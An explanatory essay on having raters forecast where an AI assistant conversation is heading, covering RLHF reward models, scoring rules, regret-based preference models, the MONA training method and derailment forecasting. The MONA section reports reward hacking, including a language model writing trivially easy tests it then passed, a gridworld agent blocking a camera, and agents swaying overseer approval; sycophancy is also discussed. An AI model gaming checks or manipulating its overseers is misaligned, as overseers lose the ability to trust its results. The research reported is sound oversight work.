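# Asking raters to forecast where a conversation is heading

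## Three questions a rater can be asked about a conversation

A trajectory forecast is a judgment, made partway through a conversation, of how likely the conversation is to reach a stated outcome, such as a quarrel or a user giving up without the help they came for. People often make such judgments when they listen to friends argue. The companies that build AI assistants mostly ask their human raters something narrower. They show a rater one reply and ask how good it is, or show two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then use the answers to shape how the assistant behaves.

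### How ratings train an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, which is a different goal from being useful to someone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to make GPT-3 more useful through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

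First, contractors wrote out good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors looked at between four and nine replies to the same prompt and ranked them. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. Training pushes those numbers to fit the rankings. If reply A has reward r(A) and reply B has reward r(B), then

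probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and a reply two points higher about 88%. In the last step the assistant writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them in place of a human, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model that imitated the contractors.

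This worked very well. Raters preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But each episode of the last step is short, ending once the assistant has answered one prompt and its answer has been scored.

In Anthropic's early work, raters also compared single replies, but they did so throughout a live conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, with about four choices in a typical conversation. More often, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters give a preference only on the final prompt. Many teams now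 have another AI model do the rating, but they ask it the same question. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the usual training algorithms also treat the dialogue up to the last user message as fixed context and improve only the reply that follows.

This method is quick, and the comparison is clean because both replies follow the same context. Nobody has to work out which of five replies caused a bad ending. The drawback is that the rater sees everything before the reply but nothing after it, and a reply's quality depends partly on how it shapes the turns that follow, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer interactions.

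### One conversation, judged three ways

In an invented conversation of six turns, counting each message as one turn, a man writes that his sister is three weeks late with her share of their mother's care-home bill. He wants help with a message to her, and the assistant drafts a short, friendly reminder. At turn 3 he says that she hasn't answered and that she always does this, and he asks for a firmer message. The assistant agrees that the silence must be frustrating and drafts one with a date for payment. At turn 5 he reports that his sister has replied, saying her employer has cut her hours. He thinks this is an excuse and wants to give the whole family the facts. The assistant writes a civil, itemised post for the family group chat, setting out what she owes and since when.

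The assistant's replies all do what the user asked, and none is rude or false. But over six turns a late payment has become a public accusation against someone who may have just lost part of her income, and the assistant never suggested that he call her.

A turn-level rating grades one assistant reply given what came before it. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reasonable rater might give these three replies a 6, a 6 and a 5, an average well above the middle of the scale. The last reply loses a point because the sister's explanation is already in the context. A better rater might have caught the problem at turn 4, but this would be hard. Suppose the choice there was between the firm draft and a question about whether the sister was short of money. The man asked for a draft, so the draft looks more helpful. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues,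 2024) argues more generally that when a chatbot lacks information, asking the user may be better than answering, but a rater can hardly know this without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does with the reaction.

A conversation-level rating is a single judgment of the whole conversation, made after it ends. A rater who reads all six turns might well give a 2. That rating reflects what happened much better, but it comes too late to help the sister. It is also one number for three replies, so anyone training on it still has to work out which of them went wrong.

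For a trajectory forecast, a rater sees only the first part of the conversation, the prefix. If the prefix is turns 1 to 4, the rater might be asked how likely it is that, by turn 10, the assistant will write something for other people to read that accuses the sister. The rater can't know about the cut hours or the group chat, but can see that the man has said she always does this, that he has already asked for one escalation, and that the assistant has gone along without asking him anything. The rater might say 35%. That is high for a conversation that began with a friendly reminder, but it still means the accusation is less likely than not, and the assistant can still change course at that point.

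The conversation above is invented, but real ones can follow the same pattern. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a sales assistant performed adequately on single replies but failed on strategy across the conversation. But in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which covers mental-health chatbots, the average of the scores for single exchanges closely tracked the scores for whole conversations.

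The main reasons to ask raters for forecasts are that warnings would come earlier and that a forecast could catch failures spread over many turns, where no single reply is bad enough to mark down. But people may be bad at forecasting. A conversation's course can depend on things neither speaker has mentioned yet, and raters who have been told to look for trouble may see it everywhere. If the forecasts are mostly noise, a reward model trained on them will learn that noise, and turn-level ratings would be the better choice.

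### Writing the question

A forecast question needs more careful wording than a rating question, because someone must be able to check later whether the forecast was right. "Will this conversation go badly?" is too vague. One rater might take "badly" to mean an insult, another a wrong answer, and a third a user who leaves annoyed.

OpenAI's labellers once had an item of this loose kind. They marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", until Ouyang and colleagues dropped the item because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The item didn't specify a particular harm, user or period, so it's not surprising that labellers had to guess.

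The question has to name an outcome that a reader could point to in the transcript. The accusation in the family chat qualifies, but "the user becomes unreasonable" would need much more definition. The question also needs a time limit, such as "by turn 10" or "before the conversation ends", though with the second the forecaster doesn't know when the end will come. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) treats this unknown horizon as one of the central difficulties of the task, because after each message the forecaster must either act or wait without knowing whether there will be another message. The researchers also need to decide beforehand whether it counts as a "no" if the man closes the window at turn 7.

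Then someone has to decide whether the outcome occurred. In the best-known research on online quarrels, the forum's moderators do this. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, count a conversation on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView as derailed if it ends with a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness or hostility. This method takes little effort and is reasonably clear, but it misses whatever the moderators miss. They also doubt that anyone could get reliable labels for whether a conversation was *on a derailing path* at some moment in the middle, because the judgment is so subjective. A forecast made at turn 4 therefore has to be scored against the ending, since there is no separate fact about turn 4 to score it against. The family quarrel has no moderators, so two readers who haven't seen the forecasts could decide, with a third to break ties.

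Finally, the rater can answer with a yes or no, or with a probability, which carries more information. Tran and colleagues write the forecast after message *t* as P(event | conversation up to *t*). The usual way to turn this into a yes or no is to pick a threshold and raise an alert, or trigger, once the probability goes above it. Kim and colleagues object that this confuses what the forecaster believes with what the forecaster should do. A forecaster may think a quarrel is fairly likely and still be right to wait one more turn, if there is a decent chance that tempers will cool.

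### Scoring the answers

There are four basic measures for alerts. Recall is the share of conversations with the bad outcome in which the forecaster raised an alert in time. The false positive rate is the share of conversations that ended well in which the forecaster raised an alert anyway. Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the forecaster got right, either by raising a timely alert or by correctly raising none. Horizon is how many turns before the outcome the correct alerts came, on average. In the family conversation the accusation comes at turn 6, so an alert after turn 4 has a horizon of two. None of these measures means much alone, because a forecaster who raises an alert at the first message of every conversation has perfect recall and the longest possible horizon, but also a false positive rate of 100%.

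The base rate, or how common the outcome is among all conversations of that kind, misleads intuition more than any of the others. Suppose a forecaster with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate is given 1,000 conversations from two different places.

| Base rate | Bad conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of never raising an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
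| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 | 17% | 80% | 95% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in both rows. In the second, five out of six alerts are wrong, and never raising an alert would have been more accurate. Researchers often test on balanced sets, as Kim and colleagues did by choosing conversations so that half ended in a personal attack. This is fine for comparing forecasters, but estimating how many false alarms a real service would produce requires redoing the calculation with the real base rate.

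Probabilities need a different score, and the most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A rater who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the quarrel happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A rater who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

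Squaring the gap discourages exaggeration. Suppose a rater believes a conversation has a 70% chance of going bad. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. The base rate causes trouble here too. Where 5% of conversations go bad, a rater who always says 5% averages about 0.048, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish the conversations that will go bad from the rest. A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

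The lazy forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the conversations to which a rater gives 30%, about 30% should reach the outcome. Probabilities can't be taken at face value without calibration, but calibration doesn't show that the rater can tell one conversation from another. The same test applies to reward models, because their scores are forecasts of a sort. Bai and colleagues checked how often the higher-scoring reply won, and for models trained only on helpfulness data, the win rates fitted the formula for preferences very well. But those models forecast which reply a rater will pick now, not what the reply will lead to.

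The last measure, inter-rater agreement, concerns the raters themselves. Raw percentages flatter them, since people agree by luck. If two raters each flag a random 10% of conversations, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly by both flagging nothing. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two raters actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is based on the same idea and can be used with missing ratings and graded scales.

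Agreement between raters is fairly low even for ordinary turn-level ratings. The labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are roughly 0.45 and 0.26. Agreement also depends heavily on the exact question. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in crisis, clinicians labelled the same conversations in two ways. Kappa was 0.64 when they checked the final reply against a written list of criteria, but about 0.03 when they labelled each turn. The researchers had hoped to use the turn-by-turn labels to locate where a conversation got worse, but they withdrew that analysis.

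Disagreement between raters is a little less damaging to forecasts than to ratings. If one rater says 20% and another says 60%, researchers can score both forecasts once the conversation ends, whereas no later event can settle whether a reply deserved a 3 or a 6.

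## What a forecast adds in theory

A turn-level rating leaves out whatever happens after the reply. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, called value, which is the total reward expected from a given point onward under a stated way of continuing. A chess program that only counted captured pieces would play badly, because capturing a pawn may lead to losing the queen two moves later. Chess programs therefore also estimate the value of the resulting position.

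In a conversation, the position is the prefix and the move is the assistant's next reply. The assistant's way of choosing replies is its policy, written π. Two quantities describe what lies ahead:

V^π(s) = total reward expected after prefix s, if the assistant follows π

Q^π(s, a) = total reward expected after prefix s, if the assistant gives reply a and then follows π

Both are averages over everything the user might say along the way.

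### From a percentage to a value

Suppose the only thing that matters in the family conversation is whether the assistant writes a public accusation against the sister. The assistant gets a reward of −1 at the turn where it does so and 0 at every other turn. The expected total reward from any prefix is then minus the probability of an accusation, so a rater who forecasts 35% after turn 4 has estimated the value at −0.35. Good outcomes can be included in the same way. If getting the bill paid earns a reward of 2 and the rater gives it a 40% chance, the estimate becomes 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45.

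Forecasts made before and after a reply can show how much that reply changed the likely outcome. Suppose that at turn 4 the assistant is equally likely to write the firm draft or to ask whether the sister is short of money. The chance of an accusation is 35% after the draft and 15% after the question, so it averages 25% before the reply. The draft therefore raises the chance by ten percentage points, and the question lowers it by ten. This difference, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is called the advantage of a reply.

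Advantages let us divide the blame among three replies, which we can't do with a single rating of 2 for the whole conversation. The rater has to forecast immediately before and immediately after each reply, because the user's messages change the forecast too. For example, the news at turn 5 about the sister's hours would change it without the assistant having done anything.

### Two models of a rater's choice

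The usual way of training on preferences has no explicit place for value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine the assumption behind it. They study choices between two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as a few moves in a game. Nearly all earlier work assumes that people prefer the segment that collects more reward while it lasts, a sum known as the partial return. If logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the assumption is

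probability of preferring segment 1 = logistic(rewards in segment 1 − rewards in segment 2)

For chatbots a segment is one reply, and this becomes the formula that OpenAI used to fit its reward model.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead. Regret is the amount by which a segment reduces the best total that was available when it began:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

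probability of preferring segment 1 = logistic(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

Here V* is the value under the best possible policy. A segment has a regret of 0 if every action in it is optimal, and a positive regret otherwise.

Their example compares two driving segments. In the first, a car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape and loses a little reward. Partial return ranks the first segment higher. Regret ranks the second higher, and most people would probably agree, but only because they can see that the first car is about to crash.

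The same thing can happen with two replies to one message. Suppose reply A is the firm draft, which pleases the man now, and reply B is the question about his sister's money.

| | Reward now | Value of what follows | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Reply B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return compares 2 with 1 and picks A with probability logistic(1) = 0.73. A rater who judges by regret picks A with probability logistic(0 − 4) = 0.02. Both raters saw the same replies and agree about how good each one is right now, so the difference comes entirely from the forecasts of −3 and 2. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the value of the starting point cancels out when both segments begin in the same place, as they do here.

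If both segments have the same start and run to the end of the conversation, and there is no randomness, the two models give identical results because nothing is left to forecast after the last turn.

Conversations involve chance, since nobody knows how the user will react. For such cases, Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which averages over the possible results. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. Similarly, the sister might laugh off the post in the family chat. A rater who read that ending could easily overlook the risk of a quarrel that the reply had created, while a rater who had to forecast beforehand would have counted it.

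### What the proofs establish

How people actually judge is a separate question from which kind of judgment a machine would learn more from. Knox and colleagues imagine raters who follow one of the models exactly and compare every possible pair of segments infinitely many times. They call a model identifiable if those choices are always enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

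The regret model is provably identifiable. The best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments at the top of the ranking contain only best actions. The ranking therefore shows the best actions in every situation.

Partial return can fail in a simple gamble. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal chances. The risky action is better by half a point on average, but if the prize were 9 instead of 11, it would be worse by half a point. In both cases, a rater who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so we can't tell from the rater's choices whether the gamble is worth taking.

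Varying task length is also a problem, because adding the same constant to every reward can change the best behaviour without changing any comparison between segments of equal length. If each step in a maze loses 1 point, the best plan is to get out quickly, but adding 2 points to every step makes it best never to leave. Conversations vary in length too, so a developer who added up reply scores over a conversation might train the assistant to drag it out or cut it short, depending on a constant that the ratings don't determine.

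The last failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. When each segment contains only one action, partial-return preferences carry no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models uses such segments, since raters compare single replies.

These results assume ideal raters who have unlimited patience and know the best continuation from every situation. They show that judgments that include a good forecast would contain information that judgments of immediate reward lack, but not that people can supply that information.

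### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices better by recruiting people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and teaching them a simple game. A delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions described the score as the van's earnings in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

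They measured each model's fit by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57, which is roughly like giving people's actual choices probabilities of 54% and 57%. Regret was the better model, but it still described people's choices rather poorly.

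Another result is more direct evidence of forecasting. Among pairs of drives whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to choose the drive that left the van in a better position. The rank correlation between preferences and the change in value was at least 0.3.

The researchers also trained reward functions on these preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. Taking the future into account therefore reduced the number of preferences needed. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than driving at random.

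A van on a grid is much easier to forecast than a family quarrel. Participants could see the whole map and knew what everything was worth, and each move had only one possible result. The task wasn't trivial, because the designers made the best route hard to find from most squares. They acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, and that this will be less true where people have less expertise. They also suspected that training and a different interface could change how people judge, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* examines.

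### Raters may be forecasting already

Researchers were treating human feedback as a forecast long before chatbots. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people teach a program to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing its moves. The program picked the move it expected the trainer to reward most right away, whereas a standard reinforcement learning program tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the long-term consequences. A person who knows Tetris can punish a badly placed block before the gap underneath it causes trouble.

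By its third game the program was clearing about 66 lines, while the other methods in the comparison cleared 5 or fewer. It never did better than that, and the best of the other methods eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines, after 3,000 games of practice. The trainers' foresight gave the program a very fast start, but the other methods got much further with long practice.

Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer removes the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action caused a later result.

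*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to chatbots. Standard training maximises the score of each reply and ignores later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, since rewards ought to add up over a conversation. But if raters judge by regret, the so-called reward model has learned how much worse each reply is than the best one available, counting the effects on later turns. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then correct, and the code doesn't need to change.

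If that is what raters do, asking them for a forecast adds much less, because they are already making one. But the finding is about vans, and people who read chatbot replies may judge quite differently. A busy rater told to choose the more helpful reply may never think about where it could lead. Even a rater who does records only a preference for one reply, so nobody can check later how good the forecast was.

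The interpretation also matters for training on more than one turn. If scores already include the future, a developer who adds them up over a conversation is misusing them. Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm when the scores are exact, but errors in learned scores can bias a program toward ending a task too early or never ending it. Treating the scores as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those 75, the researchers' account of this bias correctly predicted which approach would do better.

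### The assistant as it is, or at its best

"Where is this heading?" leaves open how the assistant will behave for the rest of the conversation. The rater could assume that it will carry on as it usually does, or that it will do as well as possible from here. For the family conversation the answers might look like this:

| How the assistant continues | Chance of accusation after the firm draft | After the question about money |
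|---|---|---|
| As it usually does | 35% | 15% |
| As well as possible | 4% | 4% |

The draft more than doubles the risk when the usual assistant continues the conversation, but it does no harm with an ideal assistant, which would ask about the sister's situation one turn later. A rater who knows this assistant's habits will therefore mark down a draft that seems fine to a rater imagining the ideal one.

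The reverse can also happen. Flatly refusing to help at turn 4 might be the safest option for a clumsy assistant but a poor choice for one that could have helped the man settle the bill.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) separates two quantities that earlier work had treated as equivalent:

optimal advantage = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

negative regret = Q^π(s, a) − V*(s)

Optimal advantage assumes that everything after the reply goes as well as possible. Negative regret compares what the actual assistant will go on to do with the best that was possible. In the example V* is −0.04, so the draft has an optimal advantage of 0 and a negative regret of −0.35 + 0.04 = −0.31. The terms are easy to confuse because the regret in the van study assumes the best continuation, which makes it optimal advantage with the sign reversed. Confusing them matters in training, because a program that treats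 ordinary behaviour as though an ideal policy had produced it learns the wrong lesson from people's preferences.

Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to the learner's actual habits. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good.

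So people praised or blamed the dog for the same step depending on what it had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles advantage under the current policy, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is the difference between the two forecasts at turn 4. The match is only approximate, because the alright dog was doing what it always did, so its advantage was zero, yet people clearly marked it down. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behavior and partly with what they wanted from it.

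If someone will later score the forecast, the question should fairly clearly be about the assistant as it is, because the transcript shows how this assistant continued with this user and never shows the best continuation. That question is also easier for the rater to answer. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between partial return and regret for a similar reason, since its rater only needs to understand what tends to happen under the policy being judged. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise allows the policy that produced a text to differ from the optimal one.

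In principle, such forecasts are enough to train on. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback equal to Q^π or to the advantage leads a learner to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the forecasts go out of date as the assistant learns. Once it has learned to ask about the sister, the forecast of 35% is too high, and raters have to forecast again.

### Optimising one step at a time

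Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method around this kind of judgment. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

where the program learns about future rewards by trying things and seeing what pays. MONA looks for the action that maximises

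r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The program never learns from what happened later. For replies A and B, training on immediate reward alone would choose A. With an accurate overseer, MONA adds −3 to A and 2 to B and chooses B.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also find B, but the overseer is meant to guard against reward hacking, in which a program learns to collect imperfect rewards in ways that nobody wanted. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where no single step achieves the hack on its own and a person may not recognise the plan.

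The MONA paper demonstrates reward hacking with a language model that first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A separate model rates whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were far too easy. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then passed by returning the list unchanged. MONA, the paper's training method, used the same ratings but didn't let success at the coding step reward the writing of the tests. The model trained this way scored lower during training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

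The difference follows from a theorem about incentives. A program has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling it. When it chooses its action at step *i*, a MONA agent has control incentives on the state and the two rewards at that step, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on the later ones too. In the proof, an incentive exists only where a causal path runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that action. MONA removes the paths through later steps by not counting later rewards. In a conversation, an assistant trained this way would get no extra reward for flattering a user at turn 2 to get an easier request at turn 6, unless the overseer thought the flattery was a good idea in itself.

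The overseer then does the planning. If the approval equals the value of what follows under the best policy, MONA's one-step choices are optimal. If it equals the value of what follows when some expert takes over, MONA does at least as well as that expert, measured by the same reward. The overseer can therefore ask either "would this help if I took over from here?" or "will this help, given how the agent is likely to continue?" Farquhar and colleagues consider the first question safer but too restrictive, since it rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect the second to be the right one in many cases, as long as the overseer answers without seeing what the agent does next. They think that showing raters what happened next brings back some of the incentive to hack.

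### How good the forecast has to be

Real overseers will make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues tested how much their accuracy matters. They used a game on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver just one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both.

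The researchers gave the artificial overseer the value of every position under the intended behaviour, and added random noise to those values to imitate poor foresight. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50.

With perfect foresight, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the noise grew, the one-step agent behaved as intended less consistently, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

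A bad enough forecast can be worse than no forecast. The researchers tried adding noise to the approval with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the one-point reward for delivering a box, and also tried removing the approval altogether. Agents without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they avoided the hack better than agents with the very noisy approval.

The experiment is reassuring only about random errors, and people's errors are rarely random. The noise in the grid was unrelated to the agent's goal, but human raters may all make the same mistake, such as expecting a good ending whenever the assistant sounds warm and confident. Training would then teach the assistant to exploit that mistake.

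Farquhar and colleagues say the same about their own method. The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval, which includes making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. MONA also doesn't help with hacks that need only one step. Their example is sycophancy. If raters like replies that agree with the user, an assistant can earn a high score by agreeing, without any plan. In the family conversation, a single sentence telling the man that his sister is taking advantage of him could be enough. They suggest combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps better.

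Training an agent on an overseer's forecasts also limits its performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. The Go program AlphaGo once beat a champion partly through a move that looked like a mistake to expert players, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. They developed it for later systems whose plans people may not be able to follow.

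## Predicting when online discussions turn hostile

Training on forecasts makes sense only if the early part of a conversation contains some sign of how it will end. Most of the evidence comes from arguments between people on Wikipedia and Reddit, which researchers have used since 2018 to train models to predict personal attacks.

Models are better at recognising an attack that has already happened than at forecasting one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested a small language model called BART on Wikipedia discussions, half of which ended in an attack. BART sorted the discussions with 95.5% accuracy when the transcripts included the last comment, and with 65.4% accuracy when the researchers removed it. Guessing would have scored 50%. Most research since 2018 has tried to improve forecasting accuracy.

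### Building a fair test

The first difficulty was finding enough conversations that turned hostile. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, reconstructed about 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so reading at random would have taken too long. Instead, they scored comments automatically for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and looked for conversations in which every comment scored below 0.4 until one scored 0.6 or more. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who began the conversation, which ruled out passing vandals.

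Three crowdworkers then read each of 3,218 of these candidates and judged whether the last comment was a personal attack. They agreed only 67.8% of the time. Because the judgment was so subjective, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 435 conversations (14%) that all three judged to end in an attack. A second group of crowdworkers checked that the earlier comments were civil, and they agreed 87.5% of the time.

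Some subjects attract more attacks than others, so a model could score well just by flagging conversations about politics. To prevent this, the researchers paired each conversation that derailed with the civil one closest in time on the same talk page. Including some examples they had checked by hand, the dataset had 1,270 conversations in about 635 pairs, with an average length of 4.6 comments.

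The task was to read the first comment and first reply in each of two paired conversations and predict which conversation would end in an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on several kinds of information from those comments and replies.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| How experienced the editors were, and whether they were anonymous | 51.2% |
| Which words they used | 56.7% |
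| Automatic toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness cues and the type of opening | 61.6% |
| Toxicity scores, politeness cues and type of opening | 64.9% |

The politeness cues are fairly intuitive. Conversations that derailed were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you", while those that stayed civil were more likely to open with thanks, a greeting or a hedge such as "it seems". First replies with a lot of "you" tended to come before attacks, and first replies with sentences starting "I" or "we" tended to come before civil discussions. When the future attacker spoke first, the eventual victim's reply was also blunter than usual, so some of the warning signs came from the victim.

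These cues also helped predict attacks that came later than the next comment. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, the model that used politeness cues and opening types reached 67.4% accuracy, while the model that used only words dropped to chance. Human volunteers still did better, with 72% accuracy on a sample of pairs.

The cues are correlations, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and only randomised experiments could show what causes a conversation to derail. Editors who open with a greeting may be people who wouldn't have started a fight anyway. If so, teaching an irritable editor (or a chatbot) to say hello would make the forecast more favourable, but the conversation would be just as likely to turn hostile.

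### Forecasting after every comment

Comparing two openings is also rather artificial. A moderator has one conversation, doesn't know how long it will last, and needs a forecast that changes as comments arrive. A model that reads only the first two comments misses everything after them, and one that needs ten comments is too late if the attack comes in the sixth.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model called CRAFT that makes a new forecast after every comment. It has three parts:

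1. One network goes through a comment word by word and turns it into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A second network takes those lists in order, one per comment, and keeps a running representation of the whole conversation, which it updates whenever a comment arrives.
3. A small classifier turns the running representation into a probability that the conversation will derail. If the probability goes above a threshold after any comment, the model triggers.

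The researchers expanded the Wikipedia set to 4,188 conversations and built a second set of 6,842 from ChangeMyView, using the moderators' removals as labels, but networks of this kind need far more labelled examples. They therefore first trained the two networks as a chatbot, which learned to write the next comment in about a million unlabelled conversations from Wikipedia, or more than 600,000 from Reddit. They then added the classifier and trained everything on the labelled set. CRAFT did no better than guessing without the chatbot stage.

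CRAFT's accuracy was 66.5% on Wikipedia and 63.4% on Reddit, with high false positive rates of 44.1% and 50.7%. When it correctly predicted an attack, its first warning came on average three comments before the attack on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. More than half of the Wikipedia warnings came at least three hours early, and 39% at least twelve hours early, which would often be enough time for a moderator to step in.

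Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also tested whether CRAFT used the order of comments or simply added up the rude words. They took conversations in which CRAFT had triggered and shuffled the comments before the one that set it off. It no longer triggered in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and 12% of the Reddit cases. When they shuffled the comments in all the training and test data, accuracy fell to 65% on Wikipedia and 59.5% on Reddit. CRAFT therefore did use the order, but on Wikipedia this raised its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

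### Training on one question and using another

CRAFT's training examples each contained all of a conversation except its last comment, and a label for whether that comment was an attack. This trained the model to predict whether the next comment would be an attack, but in use it had to predict whether any later comment would be one. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, pointed out this mismatch and tried to fix it by cutting each training conversation at several points and giving every piece the same label. For example, a conversation that ended in an attack at comment 6 would produce examples ending at comments 3, 4 and 5, all labeled as heading for an attack.

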